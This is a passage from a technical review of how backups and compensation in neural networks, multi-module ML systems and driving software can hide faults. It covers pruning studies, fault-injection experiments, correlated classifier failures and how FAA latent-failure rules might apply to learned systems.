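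In such cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first place to third or fourth. Across all languages, accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the model wrote its most probable answer, but by only 0.7 points when it sampled ten answers and only one had to be right. These results fit a network in which many parts each add a little to the right answer's lead, and pruning removes enough of them for another answer to rank first.

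Removing whole layers does more damage, and some test scores hide it. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed two of the 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B. Its score for function calling, which means writing correctly formatted requests to other software, fell to zero. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 32% to about 24%, no better than guessing among the four options per question. Expressed as 76% of the original score, the same result makes the damage look smaller.

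With only one layer removed, the model had kept at least 75% of every score except the one for mathematics. Perhaps each layer compensated for the loss of the other. But a function call with one wrong argument counts as a complete failure, so the result could also be a threshold effect, as in Ye's sorting networks.

An unchanged average score can also hide changes inside the model. Researchers sometimes measure overall quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) found that 6-bit storage and pruning, compared at about the same perplexity, damaged largely the same features (directions in the residual stream). The overlap was 0.86 in one model and 0.79 in another, where 1 would mean identical sets. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) trained an on-off switch for each attention head, with a penalty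 for any rise in the average prediction error. Switching off the heads that seemed redundant by this standard made the model repeat less of its training text word for word. That is probably a welcome change, but it shows that heads with no visible effect on the average can still affect a specific behavior.

### Compression in a circuit that compensates

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measures compensation separately from flipped answers and damaged features, which don't show whether other parts of the network compensated. In Pythia-410M, the researchers used a deliberately crude rounding method to store the weights of the ten most important retrieval heads as 4-bit integers. The heads' direct contribution to the right answer's lead fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up for about two thirds of the damage.

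Larger models compensated for less of the damage. The researchers chose how many heads to quantize so that the direct loss was about half a logit in each model. In Pythia-410M, 55% of that loss reached the output, compared with 91% in Pythia-12B. In the OPT family, the share rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. A developer who tests a compression method on a small model may therefore underestimate the damage to a large one. The same damage is also easier to detect in the larger model's output, which helps anyone looking for hidden defects.

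To see what the backups contributed, the researchers set retrieval heads to zero and froze the backup heads at their intact outputs. In a third condition, they also froze the heads that normally lower the right answer's score. All figures are in logits, and a negative fall means that the lead grew:

| Model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in the lead | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and opposing heads frozen |
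|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the loss doesn't show in the output, mostly because the opposing heads subtract less than usual. They normally subtract an amount equal to a quarter of the final lead, compared with about 5% in the largest model. But backups still matter in the largest model, where freezing them increases the fall by 0.30.

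A developer who compresses a whole model also compresses its backups and opposing heads. These experiments always spared the opposing heads, so they can't show how much compensation would survive whole-model compression. When the researchers removed half of the other heads at random, net compensation averaged around zero. The pruning may have removed the backups too, or disrupted signals that other parts needed.

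### Pruning methods that allow for compensation

According to *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026), pruning methods typically score each head in isolation. If heads A and B form an OR gate, both score zero, and such a method may delete both. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recalculates its gradient scores after every removal, so it keeps B once A is gone, much as ACDC does.

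This protects the output, but the pruned network now depends entirely on B. The method has worked as intended, since pruning is meant to remove spare capacity. A developer who also wants the network to survive later faults would have to keep A on purpose, and a score based on the output gives no reason to do so.

Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CoCurve*, estimate how removals combine. If the heads and groups of neurons in $S$ are already gone, their estimate of the extra damage from removing $u$ is

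$$\Delta R(u \mid S) = \tfrac{1}{2}H_{uu} + \lambda \sum_{v \in S} H_{uv}.$$

The first term is the damage from removing $u$ alone. $H_{uv}$ is positive if removing $u$ and removing $v$ shift the model's predictions in the same direction, and negative if the shifts partly cancel. $\lambda$, set between 0 and 1, determines how much these combined effects count. The method calculates every $H_{uv}$ from single removals, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs 768 removals instead of the 294,528 needed to test every pair.

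The damage grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits, so two equal shifts that simply add up do four times the damage of one. $H_{uv}$ can therefore be positive even when neither part backs up the other. In an OR gate, all the terms are zero, so the formula predicts that removing both parts is harmless. As a safeguard, the method prunes the model with several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the version whose predictions on fresh text changed least, but this helps only if one of those versions has kept a part of the gate.

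The gains over other methods are modest. With 30% of the parameters removed, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.0% on twelve tasks, compared with 48.0% for the best alternative and 65.2% before pruning. When Gong and colleagues also removed parts that scored low individually but had strong links to one another, 19 of 20 groups of scores fell, by as much as 23.7 points. A low individual score therefore does not reliably show that a part is safe to remove.

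Other methods repair the network after pruning. *GRAIL* (2026) adjusts the remaining parts of each layer to reconstruct the output of the deleted ones, using measurements from layers it has already pruned. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) makes up for lost contributions in the attention heads. Like retraining around a planted fault, these repairs can restore the network's score while leaving it without the spare parts it lost.

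A developer who deletes a capability's main circuit may not remove the capability, because other parts of the network can compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, GPT-2 small could still pick the right name without its three main heads for that task. But not every capability has such a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the main circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models, searched again, and found no compact circuit that could take its place. The search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

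### Removing a part and training without it

Ablating a part shows how much one trained network relies on it, while training a new network without the part shows whether a network needs it to learn the task. The results can differ greatly, as Tian (2026) found in *Beyond receptive fields* with networks that label each position along a genome. Some blocks in these networks combine information from distant positions. Removing them from a trained network lowered accuracy on simulated genomes by 35.1 percentage points, but a network trained without them was only 4.2 points less accurate than the full one. On real human genomes, the differences were 29.2 and 1.8 points.

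The blocks also contained normalization steps that rescaled each value using averages over the whole sequence. These averages gave every position a rough summary of all the others. Ablation removed this summary along with the blocks, but a network trained without the blocks could learn to get it from the remaining normalization steps. When Tian normalized each position separately, which removed the summary, the two methods gave similar losses of 43.7 and 37.4 points.

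Retraining can give false reassurance about how a network already in use will respond to a fault. Suppose parts A and B form an OR gate, so either one is enough for the network to do a task. A new network trained with neither part might learn to do the task with other parts and score just as well, but the existing network would still fail if A and B both broke.

The pruning studies also differ in how far they let the network adapt. Michel and colleagues left the remaining weights unchanged. Hooker and colleagues pruned during training, so their networks could adjust. They also compared groups of separately trained networks rather than one network before and after pruning. Dhoka and colleagues pruned finished models and then retrained them briefly. After retraining on a million tokens, their Llama model averaged 83% of its original scores, with any score above the original counted as 100%.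 A retrained network may rely on different components, so earlier findings about which components back up others may no longer apply.

### How to show that a backup was lost

A lower score after pruning is weak evidence of a lost backup, because the deleted parts may have been doing useful work of their own. An unchanged score is no evidence that the backups survived. To find out, a researcher has to cause the same fault in the network before and after pruning. The margins below are invented:

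| Network | Margin with A working | Margin with A damaged | Loss from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| After pruning that removed A's backup | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| After pruning that removed other useful parts | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

An ordinary before-and-after test uses only the first column of margins, so it would flag the third network and pass the second, even though only the second has lost its protection.

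A fault in A may do more harm after pruning because pruning has made the whole network more fragile. As a control, the researcher could instead remove other parts that match the suspected backup in number, depth and effect on the output, and then damage A again. If the suspected backup does compensate for A, restoring it alone to the pruned network should bring back most of the network's tolerance to the fault. The researcher should measure logits rather than accuracy, and test heads or fairly large groups of neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that importance scores for single neurons were not reproducible, and recommends groups of at least about 100.

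The freezing experiments in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* come closest to a before-and-after study of pruning or compression. They show that backups reduce the harm from damaged retrieval heads, but the researchers fixed the backups' outputs instead of pruning or compressing them. Repeating the experiment on a model before and after ordinary compression would show how much of that protection compression removes.

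## Studies of systems built from several learned modules

Many products join several trained networks, feeding the output of one into the next. A pedestrian detector, for example, may use another network's distance estimates. People can read much of what passes between such modules, which makes the modules easier to check than attention heads. A tester can compare a list of detected objects with the original photograph, correct the list by hand, and see how the rest of the system responds.

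### A caption that got worse

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three modules in sequence, which its developers trained separately. A visual detector scores words from a vocabulary of 1,000 by how likely they are to fit the photograph. A language model, which receives the words but not the photograph, writes 500 likely sentences. A reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

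The researchers paid people online to correct one module's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had people rate the new caption. They did this for 1,000 photographs:

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
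| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three modules | 86.9% |

Correcting the detector, the language model and the reranker separately raises the share by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5. Correcting all three together raises it by 29.1 points, so on average the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains.

Single photographs can behave differently. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the detector wrongly listed "computer" with a score of 0.91 and gave "glasses" only 0.63. The system wrote the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After people deleted "computer" and raised the remaining scores to 1, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although there was no person in the picture.

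Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) suggest in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that the higher score for "glasses" favoured sentences that mention glasses, and that the language model probably rates a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses. If so, the detector's low score had been hiding a weakness in the language model, and correcting the score exposed it.

This is one photograph, and correcting the detector clearly helped overall. The drop after correcting activities was seven photographs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Kästner and colleagues suggest that some models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs, but this example doesn't show that, because nobody trained the language model on the detector's mistakes.

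It is also hard to tell which module is at fault. The system captioned another photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57, and the language model had ranked the sentence 108th out of 500, but the reranker still selected it. Any of the three modules could have prevented the error. Kästner and colleagues contrast this with tax software, where a specification defines the right output of each module. Repairing a module there may expose a bug elsewhere, but it should never make the whole system less correct. Learned modules have no such specification, so repairing one may make the whole system worse.

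### Improvements that defeat themselves

A downstream module trained on another module's errors can do harm once those errors are corrected. Suppose one network overestimates every distance by 10%, and a braking network trained on its output learns to treat a reading of 55 metres as 50. If someone corrects the first network, the braking network treats a true 50 metres as about 45. Retraining the braking network on the corrected output solves the problem.

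Retraining does not always help, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail*. They call a change a self-defeating improvement if it makes an upstream model better on its own test and a downstream model worse, even after the developers have retrained the downstream model. To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's excess error into three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
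\mathbb{E}[\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^*)] ={}& \mathbb{E}[\ell(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^*)] && \text{(upstream error)}\\
&+ \mathbb{E}[\ell(w_H^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger \circ v)] && \text{(approximation error)}\\
&+ \mathbb{E}[\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w_H^\dagger \circ v)] && \text{(estimation error)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the downstream task, $v$ is the upstream model, and $w \circ v$ is the trained downstream model $w$ applied to $v$'s output. The best possible solution to the task is $w^*$. The best possible model that uses only $v$'s output is $w^\dagger$, and $w_H^\dagger$ is the best such model of the type the developers chose, such as a linear classifier. The three parts add up to the whole because the intermediate terms cancel.

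Improving the upstream model can increase any of the three errors. Upstream error grows if the new model discards information that the downstream task needs. For example, a network could get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same internal values, which would ruin a later module's ability to tell breeds apart. Approximation error grows if separating the classes in the new output requires a curved boundary and the downstream model can only draw straight ones. Estimation error grows if the best downstream model becomes more complex and the available training examples are no longer enough to find it.

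The errors of two upstream models may also cancel. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with classifiers, but the arithmetic is easier with distances. Suppose that one network's estimate is too long by a varying amount, typically 2 metres, and that a second network's estimate is too short by the same amount each time. Their average is always right. The developers then replace the first network with a better one, whose errors are typically 1 metre and unrelated to the second network's. The average is now off by about 1.1 metres. Even a retrained downstream model that weights the two estimates as well as possible is off by about 0.9 metres, because the new network's errors don't offset the second network's.

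This is masking between modules, because both original networks are poor but get a perfect score when the final output is tested. Wu and colleagues built their version by hand, but they think such dependencies could arise in practice. One example is a model that predicts ad clicks and another that predicts purchases, since nobody can buy without clicking first.

Their measured example is a system that finds cars and pedestrians in pairs of photographs taken side by side. One network estimates disparity, the distance each point shifts between the two photographs, which is larger for closer objects. The system turns these disparities into a 3D cloud of points, and two other networks detect cars and pedestrians in it. When the researchers trained the first network with a different objective, its average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained both detectors of a type called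 Point-RCNN, but the car detector's average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and the pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4 to 27.6.

The car result probably arose because the new network was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new network should have helped, but the detector's training data also included people further away, whose point clouds had become noisier. When the researchers left those people out of the training data, the new disparity network raised the pedestrian score from 30.5 to 34.2, still no better than the original arrangement's 34.4.

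With a second type of detector, the car score also fell by about a point, while the pedestrian score barely changed on the same measure. A one-point difference could be normal variation between training runs, so the large drop for pedestrians is the stronger result. The researchers did not trace the harm in either case to a downstream model that had been compensating for old errors. The upstream test rewarded accuracy in places that mattered less to the detectors, or the detectors could not use the improvement.

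### Random faults in driving software

Driving software joins many more modules. Kästner and colleagues point to Apollo, the system of the Chinese company Baidu, with its 18 learned models. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, planted faults in Apollo and in NVIDIA's DriveAV while each drove a simulated car. They define the car's safety margin as

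$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it travels before it can stop. The car is safe while $\delta$ is positive. In the simulations, a hazard meant coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane.

About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. In 2,400 of them, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor that ran DriveAV. Of these flips, 1.9% led to a wrong throttle, brake or steering command without any alarm, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, which a monitor can detect. In other tests, they overwrote a module's output.

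Jha and colleagues give several reasons why the car stayed safe. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a new value soon replaces a wrong one. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands. Often nothing is close enough to hit, so even a badly wrong command does no harm.

The software can also compensate for faults that last longer. In one DriveAV run, the researchers corrupted the throttle command for 30 frames in a row, and the car sped up. The software then braked more than in the fault-free run until it had undone the extra speed. Unlike a backup attention head, the software measures the car's speed and corrects it whatever the cause, much like the rule $f = u - x$ in the toy model of McGrath and colleagues. But braking takes time and distance, and in an Apollo run, 30 corrupted frames came too late for the car to stop in time.

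### Searching for the dangerous moments

To find such moments, Jha and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. They took its structure from the architecture of the driving software and trained it on simulated runs with and without faults. They then used it to predict, for every frame of a normal run, how the car would move if one variable took a wrong value. They kept the faults for which $\delta$ would fall from above zero to zero or below.

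The study considered 41 kinds of fault in 2,400 frames per drive, or 98,400 combinations. Simulating all of them for a single drive would take 615 days. The search covered three Apollo drives in less than 4 hours and selected 561 faults. Simulating those took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused hazards. The dangerous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames across the three drives.

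In some of these frames, the software had just registered a pedestrian, and the fault deleted that detection. In others, the car was starting to brake, and the fault made it accelerate. Losing the lane markings was usually harmless because the car followed the vehicle ahead, an accidental backup for the lane detector that engineers could not count on. On a bend with no vehicle ahead, the same fault became critical.

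The contrast between zero hazards and 460 slightly overstates the advantage of the guided search. The three drives offered about 295,000 combinations of fault and frame, so at least one in 640 was hazardous. Random testing of these combinations would need about 1,900 simulations for a 95% chance of finding a hazard, or about 12 days at nine minutes each. The 5,000 random tests drew on a different mix, which included bit flips and NVIDIA's software. The guided search is still far more efficient, but it was demonstrated only on Apollo, and it can miss hazards that its statistical model fails to predict.

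DriveAV, unlike Apollo, has a separate network that looks for drivable space, which may be a more deliberate kind of backup. When Jha and colleagues erased lanes or obstacles from the output of other modules, DriveAV did better than Apollo, which they attribute to the extra network. Testing this would require disabling that network and the obstacle detector together, the equivalent of a joint ablation. If they are right, a fault in the drivable-space network could go unnoticed as long as the obstacle detector works.

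### A system with little cover

Hazards were much more common in tests of openpilot, an open-source driving agent that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, corrupted the agent's data from radar, camera and car sensors. They timed the faults for situations that a hazard analysis had marked as dangerous, such as closing in on a slower car. The situation arose and activated the fault in 3,678 of 5,640 runs, and 1,316 of those (35.8%) ended in a hazard. The driver got no warning in 30.5% of the hazardous runs.

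Faults that started at random times caused hazards in 29.0% of runs. All of these faults became active, so they produced more hazards in total than the guided faults did, 1,634 in the same number of runs. The guided method had a higher hazard rate only among faults that became active. The comparison is also uneven, because random faults lasted until the end of the simulation, while guided faults lasted only as long as the dangerous situation did.

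Openpilot estimated the distance to the car ahead from both radar and camera, but it relied mainly on the radar, and the camera's estimate had little influence on speed. Corrupting the camera's estimate never caused a hazard in 557 activated runs. A tester could easily take that result as evidence that the two sensors backed each other up. However, random errors in the radar data alone caused hazards in 35.6% of activated runs, so the camera was not covering for the radar. Corrupting the distance from both sensors caused hazards in 27.3%, so adding camera errors did not make things worse, although the errors planted in the two tests were not identical.

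No other part of the system compensated effectively for faults that affected steering. When the researchers corrupted the lane positions that the agent used to plan its path, 539 of 540 activated faults caused a hazard.

The 36% here and the zero in the random tests of Jha and colleagues cannot be compared directly as measures of safety, because the faults in openpilot persisted, while many of those in Apollo and DriveAV lasted an instant. Openpilot was also an early research version, and the researchers had to substitute their own lane detector because the real one was not public.

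### Errors between perception and control

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, planted errors in the information that the perception software passes to the control software, regardless of what might cause such errors. Their simulated car had to cross a junction through a gap in a line of five vehicles. Over 18,356 runs, about half of them with planted errors, the errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. Deleting a vehicle from that information multiplied the odds by 5.20, and hiding a whole region multiplied them by 4.92.

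A mild error often had no measurable effect on collisions. Delaying the information by about 0.3 seconds did not significantly change the odds of a collision, while a delay of about 0.6 seconds tripled them. Misjudging every vehicle's distance by the same random percentage did not significantly raise the odds either, but it reduced the smallest gap between the cars from 8.6 metres to 7.1. Nascimento and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a risk that a count of collisions would miss. This would be a good example of masking, in which damage uses up a safety margin before it causes a failure.

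The distance figures are not good evidence of hidden damage, though. In half of the conditions, the software randomly set at the start whether an error would apply for the whole run, with a chance of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, only about 18% of those runs should have contained any error, yet the average gap over all of them was 1.73 metres smaller than in the runs without planted errors. If the error-free runs among them had kept the normal gap of 8.62 metres, the others would have needed an average gap below zero, which is impossible. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision rose with the chance of an error, up to 8.53 times the normal odds at 50%. The study recommends that future work report how often the errors actually occurred.

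Simulation has other limits. This study used one junction, a simple rule for choosing a gap, and no learned perception model. Jha and colleagues left skidding, weather and slopes out of their calculation of stopping distance, and these could leave less room for braking to correct a fault. The other cars in a simulation follow a script, whereas human drivers might swerve to avoid a collision or cause one by braking suddenly. A simulated test can therefore show that a fault is dangerous in a given situation, but it gives little idea of how often such situations occur on real roads.

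### Networks that fail on the same inputs

Engineers can also place networks side by side and give each the same task, so that one can be right when another is wrong. How much this helps depends on how often they fail together. If each of two networks fails with probability $p$, and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \rho\,p(1-p) + p^2.$$

A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the networks always fail together. Suppose each fails on one input in 10,000. With independent failures, both fail on one input in 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to about one in a million, a hundred times as many. With a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about six inputs in 100,000, so the second network prevents 40% of the failures.

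Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, measured these correlations for pairs of small image classifiers. One task was to recognise handwritten letters, and the other was to sort tiny photographs into ten classes. They varied whether the two networks shared their training data, their architecture and the method for setting their initial weights. In the table, the error rates and correlations are their measurements, and the last two columns follow from the formula:

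| Task and pair of networks | Error rate of each | Correlation | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything shared | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, nothing shared | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs, everything shared | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs, nothing shared | 33.7% | 0.65 | 26% | 11% |

Changing the architecture or the method of setting the initial weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation but also made each network less accurate, so both were wrong at the same time about as often as before on letters and more often on photographs.

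The networks' confidence didn't reveal their shared failures. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how certain the two networks were, the correlation was close to 1 for the images on which they were most certain and about 0.25 for those on which they were least certain. Some of the confident shared errors may come from mislabeled images, but the result is still a reason not to trust an answer just because two networks confidently agree on it.

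The researchers also tried to train the networks to be independent by adding a penalty when one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Adding more networks helped less than it would have if the networks were independent. Five ordinary networks were all wrong on about 4% of the letters, while five independent networks with the same accuracy would all be wrong on only a few letters in a million.

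Giving the networks different inputs worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to show each of five networks the same digit from a different angle. The correlation fell to about 0.25. All five still failed together on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their failures had been independent.

These figures count a joint failure whenever two networks are both wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. A system that compared the answers could detect the disagreement and slow down or hand over control, so the figures somewhat overstate how often a failure would go undetected. They also count a success whenever at least one network is right, although the system may be unable to identify which one. A car that brakes whenever any of five networks reports a pedestrian will miss fewer pedestrians but also brake more often when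 no one is there.

Even when the correlation is very low, showing this takes many tests. To rely on the figure of one joint failure in 100 million, a tester must show that the correlation is no higher than about one in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that this takes several hundred million test inputs, about as many as testing the combined system directly.

The networks in these experiments had only a few layers and far higher error rates than would be acceptable in a car. Better networks might fail together less often, because they no longer make the same simple mistakes, or more often, because their remaining errors come from inputs that are hard for any network. Cameras, radar and laser scanners also differ from one another more than two views of a digit do. Gottschalk and colleagues did not test such sensors, so their correlations can't be used to estimate how often heavy rain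 or an unfamiliar object would make a camera and a radar fail together.

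## What safety engineering asks about hidden faults, and whether a learned system can answer

Aircraft makers have dealt for decades with backups that hide the failure of the part they cover. But until 2024, US rules allowed an airliner into service even if one undetected failure plus one more could make it crash. The FAA wrote *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for new designs of large aircraft, to close this gap.

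### A rule about two failures

The rule covers what it calls a significant latent failure. A failure is latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. It is significant if it would have hazardous or catastrophic results "in combination with one or more specific failures or events". Catastrophic means several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Paragraph (b)(4) of section 25.1309 requires manufacturers to eliminate every significant latent failure as far as practical or, where that is impractical, to minimise how long it can stay hidden. This requirement does not apply if the system would still meet the normal safety limits with the latent failure present.

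Paragraph (b)(5) covers catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that more fault tolerance is impractical. Assuming that any one latent failure has occurred, the chance that active (non-latent) failures then cause the catastrophe must be "remote", which means about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less under the FAA's guidance. The probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with a given active failure must also add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

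These limits add to the general ones, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe and each catastrophic condition must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. That figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator took one severe accident per million hours as the norm, attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, and later divided that tenth among an assumed 100 catastrophic conditions.

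Two cases adapted from the FAA's worked example show why the extra limits matter. Flights last 2.5 hours:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent failure rate per hour | 4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Hours between inspections | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that the latent failure is present by the next inspection | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rate of active failures that would complete the catastrophe, per hour | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 100,000 |
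| Chance of both in one flight | 1 in a billion | 0.75 in a billion |

Both cases meet the general limit of one in a billion, and both break paragraph (b)(5). In case 1, the latent failure is four times as likely to be present as the rule allows. Inspecting every 250 hours would fix this. In case 2, the latent failure is rare and short-lived, but once it is present, the remaining protection is three times as likely to fail as the rule allows. More frequent inspections wouldn't help there, so the manufacturer would need more reliable parts or another layer of protection.

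The rule also makes some inspections compulsory. Manufacturers must identify the maintenance tasks that keep latent failures from building up into dangerous combinations, and list those tasks among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. But the FAA prefers monitors that report a failure at once, then automatic self-tests, such as one before the first flight of the day, and only then scheduled maintenance.

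Its guidance also covers failures that don't affect performance. The aircraft must still tell the crew about such a failure if they would need to take precautions, such as landing early to reduce the time in which a second failure could occur.

Carmakers use a different measure. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, sets a latent-fault metric for hardware:

$$\text{LFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lambda_{\text{latent}}}{\sum (\lambda - \lambda_{\text{alone}})}$$

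$\lambda$ is the failure rate of each safety-related part, $\lambda_{\text{alone}}$ is the share of it that can cause danger without a second fault, and $\lambda_{\text{latent}}$ is the share that needs a second fault to cause danger and that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects. The metric must be at least 90% at the strictest of the standard's four safety levels, and the targets for the next two levels are 80% and 60%. Suppose the parts of a steering controller have a combined rate of 1,000 failures per billion hours, and 10 of them are dangerous on their own. No more than 99 of the remaining 990 may be latent at the strictest level.

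The metric covers random hardware faults. It doesn't cover mistakes in design or software, which have caused some of the best-known failures of backups.

### Backups that failed for the same reason

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes several such cases. The Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996 carried two units that measured its position and movement, with identical hardware and software. When a number grew too large for the software to handle, the backup unit shut down, as its designers had intended. The active unit shut down moments later for the same reason.

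Britain's air traffic control had a similar failure on 28 August 2023. According to NATS, the company that runs it, a flight plan contained two different waypoints with the same name. The system that processes flight plans could neither resolve the conflict nor reject the plan, so it stopped as a precaution. The Stack's *Legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos* reports that the backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feeds. But the backup applied the same logic to the same flight plan, so it stopped too. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator publishes progress report on independent review*, the failure affected over 700,000 passengers.

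An inspection that morning would have found both machines in working order, so inspecting more often wouldn't have helped.

A long record of good service doesn't rule out a shared fault either. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed at nearly the same time as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the automatic brakes and the thrust reversers. The pilots stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. No other case had been reported in more than 8.7 million flight cycles with that software.

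Having different people write the backup's software gives only limited protection against shared faults. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 students wrote programs to the same requirements. Every program passed an acceptance test, but further tests found more shared faults than independent mistakes would have produced. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, notes that engineers usually can't measure how different two versions are, so they treat the difference as extra protection beyond other safeguards.

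The case for independence is weaker for the parts of a neural network than for those programs, because one training run produced all the parts. The FAA treats any set of failures "that cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure. Read strictly, this means that two attention heads count as one part until someone shows that they fail independently, so neither counts as a backup for the other. A stray bit flip in one head's weights, however, has no obvious reason to damage the other head as well.

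### Applying the rule to a network

To apply the rule, someone has to know what each part is supposed to do. The FAA defines a failure as an event after which a part "no longer functions as intended". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that for a learned component such as a pedestrian detector, the training examples take the place of a written specification. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete.

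An attention head inside the detector has no examples of its own to check it against, so a developer can only compare it with a record of its earlier behavior. A fault present from the start would be part of that record and would look normal.

Failure rates are a bigger problem. The FAA intends its probabilities only for "statistically controllable" causes, such as parts that fail at a known rate. It deals with mistakes in requirements, design and implementation through development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and testing. A fault that training leaves in the weights resembles a design mistake. Every copy of the network has the same weights, so if a head is defective in one car, it is defective in every car from the first day. Because either the whole fleet has the fault or none of it does, a limit of 1 in 1,000 could only describe how unsure the developer is that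 the fault exists.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial substitute. The researchers estimate the probability that a classifier will mislabel a random input, given how often each kind of input occurs in use and how easily small changes to an input alter the label. An engineer can put the result into a conventional safety analysis, and the researchers tried this on underwater and ground vehicles. But the method treats the network as a black box, so it assigns the same figure to two networks that always give the same labels, even if one has lost all its internal backups.

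The inspection interval is easier to adapt to a neural network. The FAA already lets manufacturers count flights instead of hours when flights cause the wear, and a network's developers could similarly count updates.

Hardware faults fit the existing rules best, because chips do have failure rates. Stored weights should not change between updates, so a checksum (a short number calculated from the stored data) will almost certainly reveal a flipped bit, even if it affects no output. Checksums are routine in computing and require no understanding of the network, but they only confirm that the weights are the ones the developer approved.

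The test of what protection remains is the part of paragraph (b)(5) that carries over best, because it starts from the assumption that the latent failure has happened. A tester can create such a failure by ablating a head, then count dangerous errors. If the limit is one dangerous error in 100,000 decisions, showing with 95% confidence that the network meets it takes about 300,000 decisions without a dangerous error. Repeating the test for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 307 million decisions, which is a lot of computation but possible.

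The requirements for the exemption in paragraph (b)(4) are harder to meet, because the system must survive any single further failure while the latent failure is present. An OR gate with two inputs can't do that, but one with three might. To claim the exemption for every head, a tester would have to try all 523,776 pairs of heads, which would take about 157 billion decisions at 300,000 per pair.

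All of this is extrapolation, because the rule was written for aircraft systems and ablating attention heads is not an established way to comply with it.

### What guidance for learned systems asks

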